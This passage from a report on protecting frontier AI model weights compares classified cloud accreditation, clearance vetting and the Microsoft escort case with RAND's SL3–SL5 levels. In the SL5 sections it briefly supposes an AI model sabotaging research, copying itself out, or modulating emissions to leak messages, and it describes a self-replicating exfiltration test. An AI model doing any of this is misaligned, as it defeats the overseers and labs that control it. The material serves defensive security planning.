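A region for Secret defense data connects mainly to SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for Secret information. DISA describes an IL6 cloud as a "closed self-contained environment". The environment includes the systems for managing the cloud as well as those for storage and processing, so an administrator cannot run the region from the console that controls the provider's commercial data centers. The same requirement would help protect model weights, because a thief who takes over an administrator's account may not need to attack the weights directly.

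Customers can also use other circuits that comply with a national policy on approved security products. In practice, an approved encryption device sits at each end of the line, so the data can cross a telephone company's fiber. Microsoft, for example, offers both direct connections through classified networks and private connections that a telecommunications provider arranges.

A customer that buys space in an approved region still needs approval to connect its own system. According to STIG Viewer's *For Impact Level 6, the Mission Owner must process connection approval* (2024), the customer must put that system through DISA's classified connection process, as it would for any other system on SIPRNet.

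Connecting the region to SIPRNet brings back some of the risk that an air gap removes, because SIPRNet serves many organizations and an attacker who compromised one of their computers could try to reach the region from there. Inside the region, DISA lets federal customers share physical machines if software keeps them apart. It requires physical separation only from customers outside the federal government. An AI lab worried about a skilled attacker on a neighboring virtual machine would have to go beyond IL6 and specify dedicated hardware.

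People also need to move data between networks of different classifications. An analyst might want to bring public satellite images onto a Secret system or send an unclassified report out of it. A cross-domain solution is a transfer point that inspects and filters such data, and some versions physically allow traffic in only one direction. DISA's network connection guide covers these devices separately, with their own approval process.

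For model weights, the main concern is outbound traffic. A guard that passes only small text files would make stealing terabytes of weights very slow. If a lab also used the guard to release finished models, the guard would need a rule that allows weight files through. The lab would then have to control who can approve a release, because the guard could not distinguish an authorized copy from a stolen one by its contents.

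### A cloud for nuclear weapons work

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, recently set up a sealed cloud with Amazon that joins many sites. The cloud, which NNSA (2026) announced on June 30, is for Secret/Restricted Data. Restricted Data is a separate legal category for information about nuclear weapons and the material in them. The agency calls this the first cloud with enterprise authorization to process such data at the Secret level.

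The new cloud connects NNSA's laboratories, production plants and other sites across the country, so that weapons designers and builders can use the same tools. NNSA also plans to use it for simulation, data analysis and its first projects under the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up science with AI.

The example is encouraging for serious computing under these conditions, because it shows that NNSA, which is very cautious with its secrets, will put some of them in a cloud that a commercial company helped to build and will link distant sites to it. It is weaker evidence about frontier training, because NNSA announced no figures for the cloud's size or chips, and simulations and engineering tools may need far less hardware than a large training run.

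### Getting software across the gap

Commercial clouds change constantly, and their software relies on downloading updates and contacting other services over the internet. An air-gapped region has to hold its own copies of everything it would otherwise download, including operating system updates, programming libraries and the certificates used to verify that a program is genuine. The companies publish little about how they bring these in, but most of the process follows from the isolation.

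To deliver a security patch for the software that runs GPUs, for example, engineers outside the region build and test the patch, gather every other file it needs, and digitally sign the package. Staff scan it for malicious code, then carry it in on approved storage media or send it through a one-way transfer device. Operators inside the region check the signature, scan the package again, and try it on a few machines before installing it everywhere. If a file is missing, they have to repeat the transfer.

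Getting information out to fix a problem is harder still. When a commercial server crashes, it can send a detailed report to the engineers who wrote its software. A report from a classified server may contain classified data, so the operators may have to remove parts of it or diagnose the fault themselves. They must also hold clearances that the original engineers may lack. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires staff to keep computerized diagnostic equipment under control inside the SCIF, so a chip maker's technician could not plug a laptop into a faulty machine and then take the laptop home.

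A SCIF must have procedures for controlling storage media that enter or leave it. A few portable drives could hold a frontier model, so these procedures may protect its weights as much as the facility's walls do.

These steps help explain why new services usually reach classified regions late. When Microsoft announced its IL6 authorization, it offered more than 35 services in its Secret regions and 101 at FedRAMP High. Microsoft's *Azure Government Top Secret now generally available for US national security missions* reports more than 60 services at the Top Secret launch. Oracle says its classified regions are identical to its commercial ones, and DISA expects an IL6 cloud to be "an exact or close copy" of the provider's commercial service. Microsoft's numbers suggest that a close copy can still lack many services.

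Approval adds to the delay because officials authorize specific services. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* lists the components that the company's IL6 authorization covers. A new feature could work in an air-gapped region but remain off limits to customers until it is added to the list.

An air gap protects less against malicious software than against theft over the internet. A patch with hidden malicious code can pass every step above if the scanners do not recognize the code and the supplier's signature is genuine. Once inside, the code could damage a training run or weaken other defenses. The main benefit of the gap is that it makes it harder for the code to send weights to an attacker, but the code could still make it easier for someone to carry them out on a storage device.

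The C2S contract shows that providers can be reluctant to vouch for other people's software. The CIA's standard terms required the contractor to certify that it would work to keep any software it supplied free of viruses. Amazon negotiated to limit the clause to software that it had itself developed and provided. GAO considered this a material change and unfair to IBM, but Wheeler agreed with the CIA that the clause was redundant.

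The change matters to AI labs because a training cluster runs chip makers' drivers, open-source libraries and the lab's own code, much of which changes from month to month. A lab negotiating for an isolated cluster should agree with the cloud provider on who will check each of these before it enters the cluster, because the provider may accept responsibility only for its own part.

### Who approves what

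Different officials examine a classified region's building, its computer system, how each customer uses that system, and its connection to the network, so no single certificate covers the whole region.

| Approval | What it covers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| ICD 705 accreditation | A building or room for the most sensitive intelligence | An intelligence agency's accrediting official |
| ICD 503 authorization | An intelligence computer system | An official responsible for that system |
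| IL6 provisional authorization | A cloud service for defense data up to Secret | DISA |
| Authorization to operate | One customer's use of the cloud | That customer's authorizing official |
| SIPRNet connection approval | One system's link to the Secret network | DISA |

ICD 503 is the intelligence community's directive on managing security risk in computer systems. Accreditation under it draws on NIST's catalogue of security controls, as FedRAMP does. AWS cites the directive and the catalogue's fourth revision for its Top Secret regions. DISA's current guide uses the fifth revision, so a lab comparing two accredited systems should check which revision each assessor applied.

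To get IL6, a provider first needs a sponsor within the Defense Department. An independent assessor then tests the service much as for IL5, but with an extra overlay for classified information. If the region is in a contractor's building, the building and its systems also come under the National Industrial Security Program, the government's rules for companies that handle secrets. DISA reviews the assessor's report jointly with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which administers that program for the department.

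The provider must tell the department six months before any change of ownership, so that officials can review the authorization and customers can remove their data if necessary. Six months is a long notice period in the AI industry, where a cluster may change owners in less time than accreditation takes.

### What an outsider can check

The public record covers the rules well but includes little about results. GAO and the court documented the terms of the C2S contract, and NNSA announced its own cloud. The Defense Department lists the cloud services it has authorized, so anyone can confirm that a company has an IL6 authorization. But Microsoft refers requests for its authorization letter to DISA, and the assessors' findings are not public.

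Most other details come only from the companies. AWS says that its two Top Secret regions are more than 1,000 miles apart, and Microsoft says that its three Secret regions are more than 500 miles apart. The companies have little reason to lie about such things to customers who can inspect the sites, but they have reason to choose flattering comparisons. Microsoft, for example, advertises that it was the first and only provider to win IL6 at the highest ratings for confidentiality and integrity. It bases this claim on an older edition of DISA's guide, which required only moderate ratings. The 2025 edition requires high ratings of every provider at IL6.

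Two buildings with the same ICD 705 accreditation may differ in their walls, shielding and guard response times. An accrediting official may accept an alternative to a standard measure if it protects the facility equally well, and an agency can grant waivers for facilities that fall short. The intelligence community records these waivers in a central inventory of SCIFs that outsiders cannot consult. A lab that wants to copy the model should therefore write its own requirements for walls, shielding and guard response times into the lease.

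## Staffing the region: clearances, escorts and insiders

Walls and air gaps keep outsiders away from a classified region, but employees still have to replace its drives, install its patches and manage its accounts. Some of them could copy whatever the region holds. The government therefore controls who may do this work, with stricter rules for more sensitive data.

### Who may work on the systems

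FedRAMP requires providers to screen staff before giving them access, but it has no general citizenship rule. ProPublica found that engineers in China helped maintain a Microsoft cloud for the Justice Department, and that parts of the Treasury and Commerce departments also used this cloud, which was approved at the Moderate level. A lab cannot tell from a FedRAMP certification alone which country its provider's administrators work in.

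The Defense Department adds a nationality rule for its more sensitive unclassified data. Everyone with access to classified data needs a personal security clearance. The department grants clearances to contractor staff only if they are US citizens, although an immigrant can sometimes get a narrower "limited access authorization".

| Level | Who may have access |
|---|---|
| FedRAMP Moderate and High | Staff the provider has screened |
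| IL4 and IL5 | Screened US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents |
| IL6 | People with at least a Secret clearance |
| Top Secret regions | People with a Top Secret clearance, plus separate approval for any compartmented intelligence |

DISA checks a provider's clearance policy even when it reuses another agency's authorization.

### How a person gets a clearance

A clearance is the government's decision that a person may see classified information up to a certain level. RAND explains that applicants must need classified information for their official duties and have a federal agency as sponsor. A contractor's employer also needs a facility clearance, which is a similar decision about the company. Since a private lab's weights are not classified by default, an engineer who only guards those weights cannot get a clearance through that job.

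The applicant fills in a long disclosure form, Standard Form 86 (SF-86), which covers past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. A simpler questionnaire is slowly replacing it. Agencies collected only a little over 300 of the new forms in the spring quarter, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting. Missing fingerprints and other errors in a package take 12.5 days on average to sort out.

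Investigators then compare the form with police, court and financial records, and interview people who know the applicant. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does most of this work. In the last step, adjudication, officials decide whether access would be "clearly consistent with the national interest", a standard that counts doubts against the applicant. DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025) reports that the agency makes 85% of federal clearance decisions.

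The trade news site ClearanceJobs reported DCSA's average times for contractors' first clearances in 2026:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

These averages cover every case. DCSA used to report only the fastest 90%, so its older, shorter figures don't prove that the process has slowed. The Performance Accountability Council's government-wide figures are also shorter. In early 2026, the fastest 90% of high-risk cases (the category that includes Top Secret) took 148 days, against a target of 75. But ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) points out that the council's figures combine contractors with a very large number of military recruits. A cloud company should plan on about eight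 months for a Top Secret clearance.

The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80% of workers undergoing vetting can start work on a preliminary decision, based on their forms, fingerprints and a few quick checks, while the full investigation continues. The estimate is rough because only about half of agencies supplied data, and it covers all kinds of federal vetting. Still, a lab whose provider promises vetted staff should ask how many of them have received only a preliminary decision.

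The government used to reinvestigate clearance holders every few years, but DCSA ended nearly all of these reinvestigations in June 2026. It now relies on continuous vetting, in which automated record checks alert officials to possible problems such as an arrest. About 984,000 of the people enrolled with DCSA work in industry.

Automated checks can reveal a problem years earlier than a reinvestigation, but somebody has to follow up on the alerts. The number of cases waiting for follow-up tripled in one quarter of 2026, from 9,000 to 27,000. Industry representatives told DCSA that some people with unresolved cases were still working in trusted positions.

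The delays also affect whom companies hire. The Defense Department can approve an already vetted person's transfer in about two days, while a newcomer waits months. An employer that needs cleared staff quickly has a strong reason to hire people who already have clearances, even if better engineers without them are available.

### What a private employer cannot do

A lab could copy the disclosure form and hire retired federal investigators to check it, but it would lack several of the government's powers. The most important is the power to check an applicant against secret intelligence files, which may show that a business partner works for a foreign service. Without those files, a private investigator could examine the same applicant thoroughly and still miss the connection.

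The government can also learn about later arrests through an FBI service called Rap Back, which matches new fingerprint records to people already enrolled. Most private employers can't use it. Lying on the SF-86 is also a federal crime, while someone who lies to a private employer usually risks only losing the job.

Employment law sets other limits. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers from requiring lie detector tests, but exempts the government. Federal immigration law generally stops employers from reserving jobs for US citizens unless a law or a government contract requires it. A cloud company staffing an IL6 region has such a requirement, but a lab that wants the same staffing for its own cluster may not, and it would need legal advice before limiting jobs to citizens.

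### The digital escorts

In the most revealing public case about staffing, engineers in China helped maintain Microsoft's Defense Department cloud for nearly a decade, as ProPublica's *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* (2025) showed. The cloud held IL4 and IL5 data, including material that directly supports military operations.

Microsoft had a global workforce, but the department allowed only US persons to handle this data. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft program manager who worked on the problem, said defense officials raised the possibility of hiring US citizens to run the cloud, which he considered too expensive. Microsoft instead had Americans with clearances, known as digital escorts, supervise the foreign engineers. Crowley called this "the path of least resistance".

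When something needed fixing, an engineer in China would take the job through an online ticket, and an escort in the United States would join the engineer on a video call. The engineer briefly described the task, perhaps a firewall change or a software update, and sent the commands. The escort then pasted them into the government's cloud, often after little inspection, and the system ran them without the engineer ever accessing it directly.

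Many escorts could not judge those commands. Insight Global, a staffing company that supplied escorts, advertised the job in January 2025 starting at $18 an hour. Applicants needed a Secret clearance, but technical skills were only "highly preferred". One Insight Global escort told ProPublica that people got the jobs "because they are cleared, not because they're software engineers". The escort's team of about 50 handled hundreds of requests a month from Microsoft staff in China. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who helped develop the escort system, said the escorts "would have no idea" if someone ran a malicious script named "fix_servers.sh".

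Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts received specific training, and that an internal process called Lockbox reviewed requests for safety. Microsoft also used automated code reviews and audit logs. Insight Global said it assessed candidates' technical abilities in interviews. Erickson thought an engineer could do only limited damage. He also made the best argument for the arrangement, that only the people who work on a cloud service know how to repair it. Nobody has shown publicly that any of the engineers attacked the government.

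Even so, Erickson said that escorting did not prevent foreign developers from doing bad things and only provided "a recording and a witness". A recording is useful if the victim can repair the damage afterward, but it would be much less useful to an AI lab, because even a perfect log of the theft would not get its weights back.

A Microsoft cybersecurity strategist opposed the escort arrangement before it began, and a project manager at Lockheed Martin, which hired the first escorts, doubted that the pay would attract suitable people. In 2024 a former Insight Global contractor, Tom Schiller, complained to a Defense Department hotline. DISA's inspector general interviewed him and three others, then closed the case and referred it to DISA's management.

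Microsoft says it disclosed the escorts to the government, but this is true only in a narrow sense. ProPublica obtained the 125-page security plan that the company submitted to DISA in February 2025. About two-thirds of the way through, the plan says that a screened operator escorts "non-screened personnel" who request access. It doesn't mention that these personnel include foreigners working abroad or that the escorts could be a staffing company's contractors, and it makes no reference to China.

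DISA reviewed and accepted the plan. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had demonstrated escorting to its paid assessor, Kratos, but not directly to federal officials. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the Defense Department, said he had not known about the practice and blamed a failure to ask "the perfect question". That explanation seems generous to both DISA and Microsoft. A reviewer who read "non-screened personnel" could have asked who they were, and Microsoft could have added a sentence identifying them.

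Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department clouds in July 2025, days after the first report of the practice. According to ProPublica's *Pentagon Warns Microsoft* (2025), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the company a letter about a "breach of trust", ordered an outside audit and opened an investigation into whether the engineers had put anything harmful in the code. The Pentagon had announced no result from either inquiry by the end of 2025.

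In September 2025 the department changed its cloud security guide. As ProPublica reported, the new text allowed only "personnel from non-adversarial countries" to work on its clouds and required escorts to be "technically qualified" in the systems they gave others access to. Providers also had to log who escorted whom, the foreign worker's country of origin and every command run. NIST had long recommended technically skilled escorts for outsiders who repair computers on site.

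Congress then put the ban into law. ProPublica's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* (2025) describes it as covering China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and both direct and indirect access. The ban applies even when an American supervises the work, according to GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA*. GovWin describes a ban on citizens of those countries, while the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* refers to individuals in them. A provider that employs a Chinese citizen in California would have to check the statute to see whether the ban applies.

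The department has since tightened its guide again. InfusionPoints (2026), a compliance firm, advises providers that the current version allows escorts for people such as janitors and delivery workers, who need to enter the building but not use the systems. Anyone who can run commands or provide technical support must qualify in their own right.

Clearance investigators check whether a person is trustworthy but don't test whether that person can read a script. A lab renting a GPU cluster could easily make Microsoft's mistake, because the chip maker's or network supplier's engineers may be the only people who understand a particular fault. If the lab lets them help, someone with the skill to understand each command and the authority to refuse it should read it before it runs. The lab could also test the commands on machines that hold no weights.

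### Leaks by people with clearances

Clearances can also fail at their main purpose of keeping out people who will misuse secrets. Edward Snowden, who had worked as a system administrator, held a Top Secret clearance in 2013 as a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii. Whatever one thinks of his reasons, he got past the agency's controls, copied a vast number of classified files and gave many of them to journalists.

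Blocking drive ports and requiring a second person to approve large copying jobs would have helped most. The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, announced a two-person rule for system administrators soon after the leak.

Jack Teixeira, a young airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, also had a Top Secret clearance. His job was to keep computer networks running, but he could also read intelligence reports on them. From 2022 he shared classified material with friends on the chat service Discord, at first by typing it out and later by posting photographs of printed pages. He pleaded guilty and received a 15-year sentence in 2024. The Air Force's inspector general found that people in his unit had noticed him looking at intelligence he did not need but had not fully reported it.

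Teixeira's job required access to the machines but not to the reports. Stricter limits on what support staff could open would have stopped most of his reading, and automatic alerts about unusual searches and printing could have exposed him without relying on his colleagues to speak up.

Model weights are easier to protect from such people in one respect, since nobody can retype or photograph terabytes of numbers. A thief needs a storage device or a fast connection, and a lab can control both. But the lab's passwords, network diagrams and best training methods may fit on a few printed pages, so controls on bulk copying would not protect them from someone like Teixeira.

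### The private version in the SL5 Standard

Thiergart and colleagues propose a system that AI labs could run themselves as a substitute for clearances. The lab gives every position one of five sensitivity levels (SenL), from ordinary corporate access at SenL-1 to custody of the model weights at SenL-5. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", which the lab checks against sources that a private company may lawfully use.

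| Level | Vetting and monitoring | What the employee accepts |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form, periodic criminal checks, account audits | Confidentiality agreement and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the employee and references | Two-person approval for critical actions; giving notice of travel |
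| SenL-5 | Adds intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving |

The lab rescreens people every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. That is more often than the government's old reinvestigations, but between screenings a lab cannot draw on the records the government can.

The draft compensates by limiting what any one person can do alone. Only people at SenL-5 may enter the secured areas without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Critical operations on the weights need approval from two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian. Software can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can act alone. A foreign intelligence service would then have to recruit both people, or recruit one and trick the other.

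These rules require a lot of staff. Keeping two people in one hall around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or at least nine full-time employees, not counting cover for leave. The secured areas also include every office with access to the protected network, so a researcher working there needs either SenL-5 or a constant escort.

The draft specifies the sensitivity level of escorts for physical entry and requires a log of all activities, but it doesn't specify the escorts' technical skill. Weight custodians will probably know more about their systems than Microsoft's escorts did, but a lab adopting the draft should still add the Pentagon's requirement for technically qualified escorts. It should also apply that requirement to the second person in any two-person approval, because someone who doesn't understand an operation will tend to approve whatever a confident colleague proposes.

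Collecting the disclosure forms creates a risk that they will be stolen. Around the time Microsoft was designing its escort system, hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese state stole personal information on more than 22 million people, most of them applicants for federal clearances. A foreign intelligence service that stole a lab's Private SF-86 forms would learn which weight custodians have debts or relatives abroad, so the lab would have to guard the forms almost as carefully as the weights.

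Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but they leave open whether it is enough for SL5. A patient state could send someone with a clean record and truthful references, and a lab without access to intelligence files would have little chance of noticing. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that labs may need classified contracts, government information about applicants or new legal powers. All of these require the government's cooperation, so a lab would have to start negotiating long before it needed the staff.

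## Comparing accredited controls with weight security levels 3 to 5

The table below compares the government's rules with RAND's lists in seven areas, including staff vetting. The government columns give the minimum that the public rules require, and a particular region may exceed it. The SL columns come from the detailed lists in RAND's 2024 report and are cumulative, so a cluster at SL4 also needs everything under SL3.

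| Area | FedRAMP High | IL6 | Top Secret | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility | Controlled access; an ordinary commercial data center will do | Building approved for Secret data | SCIF | Two locked doors or checkpoints on every route in; regular sweeps for devices | A separate room at least; no phones or laptops nearby | Armed guards; protection equal to a SCIF; frequent equipment inspections |
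| Network | Internet connections through controlled gateways | Air-gapped; Secret network or approved circuits only | Air-gapped; approved links only | Cloud network dedicated to sensitive data | Separate setup with a few managed connections | Completely isolated network, or weights sealed inside special hardware |
| Staff | Screened by the provider | Secret clearance | Top Secret clearance, plus approval for compartments | Screening every six months for people with access to weights | Program like the one for nuclear weapons staff; no third parties | Nobody works alone; protection from threats and extortion |
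| Hardware | No rules specific to AI chips | Machines shared only with other federal customers | Measures against stray signals where a specialist advises them | Machines not shared with other organizations; reputable makers | Audited chips and firmware; encryption during computation, when available | Mathematical proof that key parts work correctly; closely vetted makers |
| Supply chain | Supply chain plan, supplier reviews, component checks | FedRAMP High plus national security controls | Controls chosen under ICD 503 | Suppliers with access must be as secure as the lab | Only reviewed software, with records of how it was built | Software written in-house or by an extremely reliable source |
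| Output limits | A control against exfiltration, but no figure | Same | No public figure | For some users, such as under 1% of the weights' size a year | Set in hardware on every connection, at about 5% a year | 50 GB a month in total |
| Testing | Assessor hired by the provider | Same, with government review of the report | Intelligence official decides; findings not public | Elite outside team with design, code and staff logins | Team used to foreign intelligence services; constant attempts to smuggle data out | In-house search for unknown flaws |

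The government's rules are strictest about buildings and people. RAND goes further than those rules on chips, software and how much data may leave, so a lab can rely on accreditation least in these areas.

### SL3 and the rented government cloud

At SL3, RAND asks for a cloud network dedicated to sensitive data and gives AWS GovCloud, "not standard AWS", as its example. GovCloud has FedRAMP High and IL5 approval, so a lab that wants SL3 could reasonably start by looking for a provider with one or both.

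But RAND also says that machines holding weights or their encryption keys must not be shared with other organizations, and notes that such sharing is common in clouds. A lab that rented ordinary virtual machines in GovCloud could therefore meet the network requirement and still break this one. Even IL6 wouldn't guarantee compliance, because it lets federal customers share machines. A lab renting a large training cluster will usually get whole GPU servers to itself, but it should still ask whether other customers share the storage systems or the servers that hold its encryption keys.

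A larger problem is that the provider's authorization covers only part of the system. When a customer rents raw infrastructure, DISA puts the network, storage, computers and hypervisors (software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) inside the provider's boundary. The customer is responsible for the operating systems and applications it runs on top. Many of RAND's rules about weights concern the customer's part.

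For example, RAND lets researchers work with weights only through an interface that makes copying difficult. It offers three ways to do this:

- Researchers use a small set of functions that the security team has checked, such as sending in text and getting the model's answer back.
- They run any code they like on a server that limits how much data comes out.
- They work freely on an isolated network, in a room where nobody may carry storage devices in or out.

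RAND would allow at most 100 people to use the limited server, 50 to use the isolated room and 20 to copy the weights. Some of its experts wanted to limit access to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. RAND also notes that many popular tools for debugging and interpretability research satisfy none of the three options, because they give the user the full weights. A provider's FedRAMP file would not show whether its tenant uses such tools.

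FedRAMP High does better on some routine work. RAND's SL3 list gives production systems seven days to install a critical security update, while FedRAMP's target for the worst flaws is 12 hours. But RAND's list requires cutting off access to systems that miss the deadline, and FedRAMP's deadlines are only recommendations. RAND's list also includes NIST SP 800-171, the standard for contractors that hold controlled unclassified information. That standard is derived from NIST's moderate baseline, so a provider at FedRAMP High should have little trouble meeting it.

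Testing is harder to compare. FedRAMP High requires red-team exercises, in which friendly experts attack the system. RAND calls for a well-funded outside team that can imitate the relevant attackers and that has the system's design, its code and an employee's login. A provider could pass a FedRAMP assessment after being tested by a much weaker team, so a lab should ask who attacked the cluster, how long they had and what they knew beforehand.

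### Why FedRAMP High is not SL4

FedRAMP High certification alone does not make a cluster SL4, although a provider might advertise it that way because RAND's SL4 list includes FedRAMP High. The list has about 40 measures, and RAND applies this one to the AI lab's own organization. The lab must put comparable controls in place but doesn't need the certificate, so a lab with weak internal security does not meet the requirement by renting from a certified cloud.

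RAND suspects that a standard cloud service cannot meet its SL4 rules for storing weights, though "a more boutique service" might. SL4 requires the lab's hardware to have at least its own room. Every connection between that setup and the outside world must pass through a simple device that cannot run arbitrary programs, such as a chip configured to pass on only requests for answers. Guards and electronic systems must also prevent two people acting together from getting in without further approval.

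RAND's staffing rule is awkward for any rented cluster because it bars third parties from ever having access to the weights or the protected setup. A cloud provider is a third party, and its technicians normally replace failed parts. The lab could do this work itself, or move faulty machines out and wipe them before a technician touches them. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is more flexible and allows vendors into secured areas under constant escort.

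An IL6 region goes beyond SL4 in some respects. It is air-gapped, while SL4 permits a few controlled connections, and its staff have government clearances. But it does not solve the hardware problems. RAND wants labs to use confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted except inside a protected area that other software on the machine cannot read, but in 2024 the GPU versions did not protect against someone with physical access to the chip. RAND also wants experts to audit the source code behind all the hardware, and says the gap is particularly large for GPUs and network cards.

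A lab also cannot assume that an IL6 assessor has checked the software it will use to run its jobs. DISA says its cloud authorization does not cover software needed to operate or configure the service. That software has to go through the department's normal software approval. RAND expects that popular machine learning platforms would fail a strict security review because they depend on so many other packages.

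RAND's most useful test for security level 4 has two parts. Inside the protected setup, the lab runs a program that keeps trying to copy itself and contact a computer on the internet, while a team of people looks for ways to smuggle data out by hand. If either succeeds, the lab finds the weakness before a thief does. FedRAMP High also requires tests of this general kind, but the provider decides how often to run them.

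At SL5, RAND's rules conflict with the government's. RAND calls for an "irrecoverable key policy", under which losing the key that unlocks the weights means losing the weights. FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection (SC)* requires a Class D provider to keep information available when users lose their keys. Since RAND's levels are cumulative, a lab at SL5 would have to reconcile the two requirements. It could store a second copy of the weights under a different key, but that would give thieves another target.

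### The SL5 Standard and its Weight Enclaves

RAND's lists cover only the theft of weights. The SL5 Standard also covers tampering and outages, and it protects research code, training data and the model's outputs. It is meant to stop an attacker with about 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues also worry that an AI model could sabotage research or copy itself out of the building, but they leave defenses specific to that risk to a later version of the standard.

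The standard calls for a private network with no outside connections. This network can link several sites, including researchers' offices. It contains the Weight Enclaves, isolated areas with the only systems that can access the weights directly. Training, fine-tuning and running the model happen there.

Suppose a researcher wants to fine-tune a protected model. She writes her code at a terminal on the wider network, in an office that meets the same physical rules as the data center. The lab tests the code and signs it cryptographically before sending it into the enclave, where the machines run only signed code. She cannot log in to the enclave and experiment there. Her results come back over a link whose hardware limits how much data can leave.

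Many experiments do not need the weights and can run outside the enclave with less review. Thiergart and colleagues expect AI models to write and run much of the code for these experiments, and they confine it to machines with few privileges on the wider network so that untested programs never run next to the weights.

Each enclave has to fit inside one building, and no network may connect it directly to another enclave. The lab uses encrypted drives to move anything too large for the outgoing link, which would make training across several sites difficult.

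The finished standard is supposed to build on IL6. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an online tool for choosing controls, describes IL6 as four lists applied in order: FedRAMP High, CNSSI 1253 (the rules for choosing controls on national security systems), an overlay for classified information, and FedRAMP+. Each list overrides earlier ones where they conflict. SL5 then changes some of the selections and adds new controls.

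Under this plan, a lab would borrow IL6's controls without needing an IL6 authorization. The mapping is unfinished. Users of the catalog can choose extra assumptions, such as that the AI may be an insider threat or that construction firms cannot be trusted, but two of the four options are called "Placeholder". The 2026 draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips. A lab with an IL6 provider therefore cannot yet look up which SL5 controls it still lacks.

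### Stricter than a SCIF

The draft goes beyond ordinary SCIF practice in its rules for cables, racks and AI chips.

A SCIF needs a secured conduit only for cables that carry unencrypted intelligence. Thiergart and colleagues require one for all enclave traffic that leaves the secured area, even if the traffic is encrypted. FedRAMP does not include this control in any class. Encryption normally makes the traffic on a tapped cable unreadable, but an attacker with knowledge years ahead of the public might know a flaw in the encryption device. The conduit makes it harder for that attacker to reach the cable.

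The draft's rules on stray signals are also stricter. A SCIF on a large campus may need little shielding, but the draft requires shielded racks for all enclave systems that process protected models, wherever the room is. The racks must weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, cutting their power by a factor of ten billion.

Besides eavesdropping by foreign states, Thiergart and colleagues worry that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary the signals to send messages out, though this is more speculative. They also list as an open question whether the racks need the full 100 decibels, so a lab should probably design for that figure but wait before ordering thousands of racks.

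The draft's requirements for chips have no real counterpart in the SCIF rules, which mainly concern the room. An AI chip normally takes its orders from a host, an ordinary computer that feeds it data and programs. Thiergart and colleagues assume that an attacker may have taken over the host. Their chip would handle weights as follows:

1. The weights arrive encrypted, and the host cannot read them.
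2. The chip blocks the host from the memory it is about to use.
3. It decrypts the weights and does the computation.
4. It encrypts the results, and only then lets the host back in.

The chips would also encrypt everything they send to each other and resist physical tampering, perhaps by erasing their data when they detect it.

Current chips do not do all of this. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, memory isolation depends partly on a protected area in the host's processor, and commercial makers generally do not promise protection against physical attack. Even if a chip runs only signed code, an attacker might run permitted operations in an order that gradually reveals the weights. The chip could enforce an approved order, or the lab could combine operations into larger blocks and check each block in advance. Thiergart and colleagues cite a research design that enforces an approved order, but it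 is uncertain whether either method would work for everything a frontier lab does.

Chip makers have to build such features in before they finalize a design, so a lab that waits until it needs SL5 will have to use whatever chips are on the market. The hardware requirements are therefore the least likely to be met in time.

### Weaker than a government system

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a private company falls short of the government in some areas. For links between sites, their draft requires encryption devices that meet at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a federal standard for cryptographic equipment. The government and its contractors can use devices that the National Security Agency has certified as Type 1, a higher standard. To compensate, the draft requires two devices in series from different makers, so that one maker's mistake does not expose the traffic. The NSA's use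 of the same "Rule of Two" in its program for protecting classified data with commercial products lends the approach credibility, but it is still unclear whether it is good enough against this attacker.

The draft also relies on private vetting, which has the limits described in the previous section, and on private accreditation. The lab's own chief security officer or site security manager, rather than a government official, decides whether the building meets the standard.

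This last weakness seems the easiest to fix and the most worrying if left unfixed. A security chief who finds a flaw in the walls of a finished data hall would have to tell the chief executive that thousands of GPUs must sit idle. GCC High's approval showed that even an outside reviewer can find it hard to refuse. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether self-certification provides any meaningful assurance. A lab could at least hire former government accreditors and let them report directly to its board.

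### What NIST's AI overlays add

NIST is writing its own overlays for AI systems. The project was called COSAiS until October 2026, when a presidential order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*.

The most detailed material so far is an outline by NIST (2026) for predictive AI, such as systems that forecast machinery failures or screen job applicants. The outline assumes that the organization has already adopted NIST's moderate baseline, one step below the one FedRAMP High is based on, although NIST says it will reconsider this. It explains how existing controls apply to AI. For instance, each training pipeline should have its own identity, with access only to the data and computers it needs.

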